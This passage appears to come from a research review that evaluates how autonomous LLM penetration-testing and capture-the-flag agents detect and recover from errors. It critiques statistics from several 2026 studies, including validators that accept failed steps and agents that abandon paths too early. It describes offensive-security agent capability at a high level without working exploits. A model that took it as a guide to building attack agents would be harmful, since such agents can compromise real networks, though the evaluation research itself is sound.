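The paper doesn't define a pivot for these measurements or say what makes one successful, and elsewhere it uses the word in two senses. Penetration testers usually mean using a compromised machine to reach another one, and PentestGPT v2's search algorithm has a step of this kind after a successful exploit. In other passages, pivoting means leaving one line of attack for another. That sense fits the table better, since each target is a single machine and Deng and colleagues interpret the 12.4 steps as premature commitment. If "successful pivots" instead refers to moving between machines, the higher figure shows only that PentestGPT v2 got further.

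By a rough calculation that assumes every path after the first began with a pivot, PentestGPT made 2.2 pivots per machine, of which 18% succeeded, and PentestGPT v2 made 6.8, of which 38% succeeded. But PentestGPT v2 also had better tools and a memory, so its new paths may have succeeded more often for reasons unrelated to the decision to pivot.

Some of the extra backtracking results from PentestGPT v2's rule for abandoning difficult paths, which made it drop an average of 4.2 paths per machine. The rule applies whether or not the agent has understood why a path failed. The next table gives results from separate tests in which Deng and colleagues raised the penalty on difficult paths.

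| Backtracking rate | Sub-tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 12% | 68.4% |
| 21% | 71.2% |
| 34% | 73.8% |
| 42% | 72.1% |
| 51% | 69.8% |

At the highest setting, the agent backtracked about four times as often as at the lowest but completed almost the same share of sub-tasks. Backtracking too readily makes an agent abandon good paths, as PentestGPT v2 did on the machine PlayerTwo.

Other agents also give up too soon. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of real-world security tasks, includes a review of 200 randomly chosen runs of Claude Code on Opus 4.5. Some agents quit after a few failed hypotheses, often because the vulnerability description was vague. Others tried arbitrary inputs without using the available feedback, so they kept changing their approach but learned little from each failure.

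*Reveree* (2026), a study of agents that reverse-engineer programs, uses a narrower and clearer measure. It defines a "productive pivot" as a move from analysing a program to building a solver for the puzzle. Successful runs had more of these pivots, and failed runs repeated more commands. The study measures both differences with Cliff's delta, which is calculated over all pairs of one successful and one failed run. It is the share of pairs in which the successful run has the higher value minus the share in which the failed run does. Cliff's delta was between +0.22 and +0.38 for productive pivots, and between −0.36 and −0.48 for repetition. At −0.48, the failed run has more repetition in 74% of pairs, assuming no ties.

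These associations don't establish that pivoting causes success. An agent usually has to understand a program before it can build a solver, so a pivot may mean the run was already going well. Similarly, repetition may not cause failure. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) also found more repetition in failed runs, but for at least one agent, repetition increased with the length of the run. Successful runs stop when they reach the goal, so failed runs may have more repetition partly because they last longer.

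Budgets also make failed runs harder to interpret. *CTFusion* (2026) reports figures for 2,866 failed attempts by EnIGMA and D-CIPHER on capture-the-flag challenges. The cost limit ended 45% of them, and in 24% the agent gave up. An agent that reaches the limit while trying a new approach may have been about to recover or on another wrong path.

Lovelace and colleagues read three logs in which the original PentestGPT stalled while running on Kimi K2.5. It had completed seven to nine of 14 sub-tasks. In one run it found a file whose name was the password, mistook the decoy text inside for the password, and spent about ten rounds guessing logins. In all three runs, the agent failed to act on useful findings and kept varying a tactic that wasn't working. But the researchers define a stall as a sustained period without new findings or a meaningfully different approach. Almost any stalled run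 would therefore show this fixation, so its presence in all three logs is weak evidence of how common it is.

### Judging adaptation directly

In September 2026, Lohrasbi and colleagues published a more systematic study of whether agents adapt. Their agents used a framework from an earlier paper, *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026). A planner proposes actions, an executor carries them out, and a validator compares the results with a success criterion and decides whether to continue, retry or stop.

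The agents attacked a corporate Windows network in two scenarios. The simpler one, which an expert divided into nine subtasks, starts on a workstation where the agent has few privileges but an administrator is logged in. The harder one has ten subtasks. It starts with administrator access to one server and leads through an intermediate workstation to a domain controller, the server that manages the network's accounts.

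The researchers varied who divided the attack into subtasks:

- An expert who had solved both scenarios by hand supplied the subtasks and success criteria.
- The acting model wrote its own subtasks and criteria from a stated objective.
- Under full autonomy, the model received the objective and what it could observe from its starting point. It had to explore the network and work out the intermediate goals itself.

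Five language models then judged each complete log. Each judge chose one main bottleneck and decided whether the agent had shown meaningful adaptation. Trying the same failed assumption with a new tool or different syntax did not count. The table shows how many times the judges found no meaningful adaptation in runs with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5.

| Source of the subtasks | Simpler scenario | Harder scenario |
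|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Acting model | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Full autonomy | 20 of 20 | 12 of 15 |

The last cell covers only three runs, because a provider's safety filter blocked one of the judges from assessing the fourth.

The 20 judgments come from only four runs, so they are weaker evidence than 20 independent judgments would be. In the simpler scenario with self-made subtasks, the Opus run gave up on one way of getting credentials, switched to another and reached the objective. If all five judges counted this as adaptation, the other three runs would account for the 15 negative judgments. The increase from 5 to 15 to 20 negative judgments may therefore mean that the number of runs without adaptation rose from one to three to four.

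The kinds of error also changed between settings. With expert subtasks in the simpler scenario, judges cited badly constructed commands in 18 of 30 judgments, a count that includes two other models. When agents made their own subtasks, judges cited unsupported assumptions in 25 of 30 judgments and missing or unverified prerequisites in 20. The expert's plan may have removed many wrong paths and left errors that were easier to fix. As in the toy model, this would raise measured recovery without making the agent better at recovering.

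The harder scenario partly fits this explanation. Even with expert subtasks, judges cited unsupported assumptions in 18 of 25 judgments there. Agents repeatedly assumed that credentials for one account would work for another, then changed tools but kept the assumption. But when agents made their own subtasks in this scenario, badly constructed commands were the most common problem, and all 20 judgments still reported no adaptation, so the type of error can't fully explain why agents fail to adapt.

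Although most judgments reported no adaptation, the judges seldom chose recovery as the main bottleneck. Of the 23 runs with complete panels, planning received the most votes in 11, executing actions in six and recovery in two. The other four were ties, one of them between planning and recovery. In most runs, the judges thought an earlier weakness explained the failure better than the lack of adaptation did. But each judge could choose only one main cause, and either a better plan or better recovery might have rescued the same run.

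The study can't show that autonomy makes agents worse at adapting, and Lohrasbi and colleagues don't claim that it does. For each combination of model, scenario and mode, they analysed only the run that had made the most progress, so the counts don't give rates for typical runs. They didn't have human experts label the logs or rerun the agents to test the supposed causes. At least four of the five judges agreed on the main bottleneck in only 12 of the 23 runs. The outcome may also have influenced the judges, because a change of strategy looks more meaningful when it works.

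### When the validator accepts a failure

An agent can't begin to recover until it notices that something is wrong. In the toy model, the recovery rate *r* can be divided into two parts:

*r* = *d* × *c*

Here *d* is the probability that the agent detects an error, and *c* is the probability that it corrects an error it has detected. If an agent detects half of its errors and corrects 80% of those, it recovers from 40% of all its errors.

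In Lohrasbi and colleagues' system, error detection depends heavily on the validator, which runs on the same model as the agent. Judges found cases where validators accepted the creation of a file or process as proof that an operation had worked. For example, the agent might start a program on a second machine that should connect back to the agent, but no connection arrives. If the validator accepts the step because the program started, the agent records that it controls the machine and moves on.

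Later steps that rely on this control fail, with error messages about those steps. The agent may rewrite them several times without returning to the earlier step that caused the failures. Someone reading the log might conclude that the agent can't adapt, even though the failure that should have triggered a new approach was recorded as a success. Lohrasbi and colleagues require useful evidence before they count a recovery bottleneck, which should exclude such cases, but their counts of missing adaptation may still include runs in which the agent didn't see that evidence because of the validator.

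The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the validators' explanations on a scale from 0 to 1, using the simpler scenario with expert subtasks. Explanations for accepting an attempt scored 0.70 on cautiousness, compared with 0.92 for rejecting one. They also scored lower on grounding in the evidence, at 0.81 compared with 0.90. This suggests that validators are too optimistic about success, but the scores don't measure how often validators accepted failed attempts.

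Mamun and colleagues had earlier checked by hand every verdict in their runs with expert subtasks, and reported that the verdicts matched the success criteria. Both findings can be true if some criteria are too weak. For example, a validator may correctly report that a file exists, even though the next step requires the program in that file to work.

A study of agents outside cybersecurity suggests that better error detection may not be enough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on question-answering tasks, using a language model to annotate each log. In 68 runs, the log contained evidence against the agents' error before the final failure, and in 60 of these no agent acted on it. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or replanning, but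 no response fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief.

The sample contained only failed runs, which helps explain why it included no successful repairs of the error. If agents had fully corrected it, many of those runs would have succeeded and been left out. Agents did repair other errors. In 11 runs, human annotators had blamed an earlier step than Wang and colleagues did. In most of these, the agents had made a real error at that step and fixed it, but a later error caused the failure.

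### Supplying the finding that the agent missed

A log can't show how an agent would have handled a stage it never reached. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for agents that fail to identify a known vulnerability in a web application. The researchers give these agents the correct identifier and test whether they can then exploit the vulnerability.

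Researchers ran five penetration-testing agents, all using Gemini 3 Pro, on 50 vulnerable applications. They tested each agent with and without a knowledge base that included exploit templates.

| Agent | Identified, without knowledge base | Exploited, without knowledge base | Identified, with knowledge base | Exploited, with knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike-AI | 54% | 66% | 90% | 90% |
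| CyberStrikeAI | 58% | 58% | 86% | 80% |
| RedAmon | 56% | 58% | 86% | 74% |
| Decepticon | 48% | 48% | 88% | 70% |
| NeuroSploit | 52% | 54% | 84% | 62% |

The paper's abstract compares an exploitation rate of up to 90%, measured with the knowledge base, to an identification rate of about 50%, measured without it. The gap is much smaller when the conditions match. Without the knowledge base, exploitation rates were at most 12 points higher than identification rates, and for two agents the rates were equal. With the knowledge base, four of the five agents were better at identifying vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. These results don't support a general claim that reconnaissance is the main bottleneck.

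The results show that an agent can fail at an early step and still be able to complete a later one. In 51 cases without the knowledge base, an agent missed the vulnerability but exploited it after receiving the identifier. If these cases cover all five agents on the 50 applications, the agents exploited 51 of the 116 vulnerabilities they had missed (44%) and 91 of the 134 they had identified themselves (68%). An end-to-end test would have counted 91 successes out of 250 instead of 142.

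This method doesn't measure whether an agent would recover from its first error on its own, because the researchers correct that error for it. An agent that would soon have noticed its mistake gets the same help as one that would have pursued the wrong vulnerability until its budget ran out.

Recovery during exploitation is also hard to see in the scores, because an agent that succeeds on its first attempt scores the same as one that fails five times, works out why and then succeeds. Yu and colleagues include error correction in the exploitation phase and interpret Hexstrike-AI's 90% as a sign of strong "iterative error recovery". Without a count of failed attempts and repairs, we can't rule out that the 90% came mostly from good templates that prevented errors.

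Researchers could use the same setup to test recovery by sometimes supplying a plausible but wrong identifier. Every agent would then start with the same false information, and researchers could see from the logs how many attempts each agent made before checking the identifier and whether it went on to find the real vulnerability.
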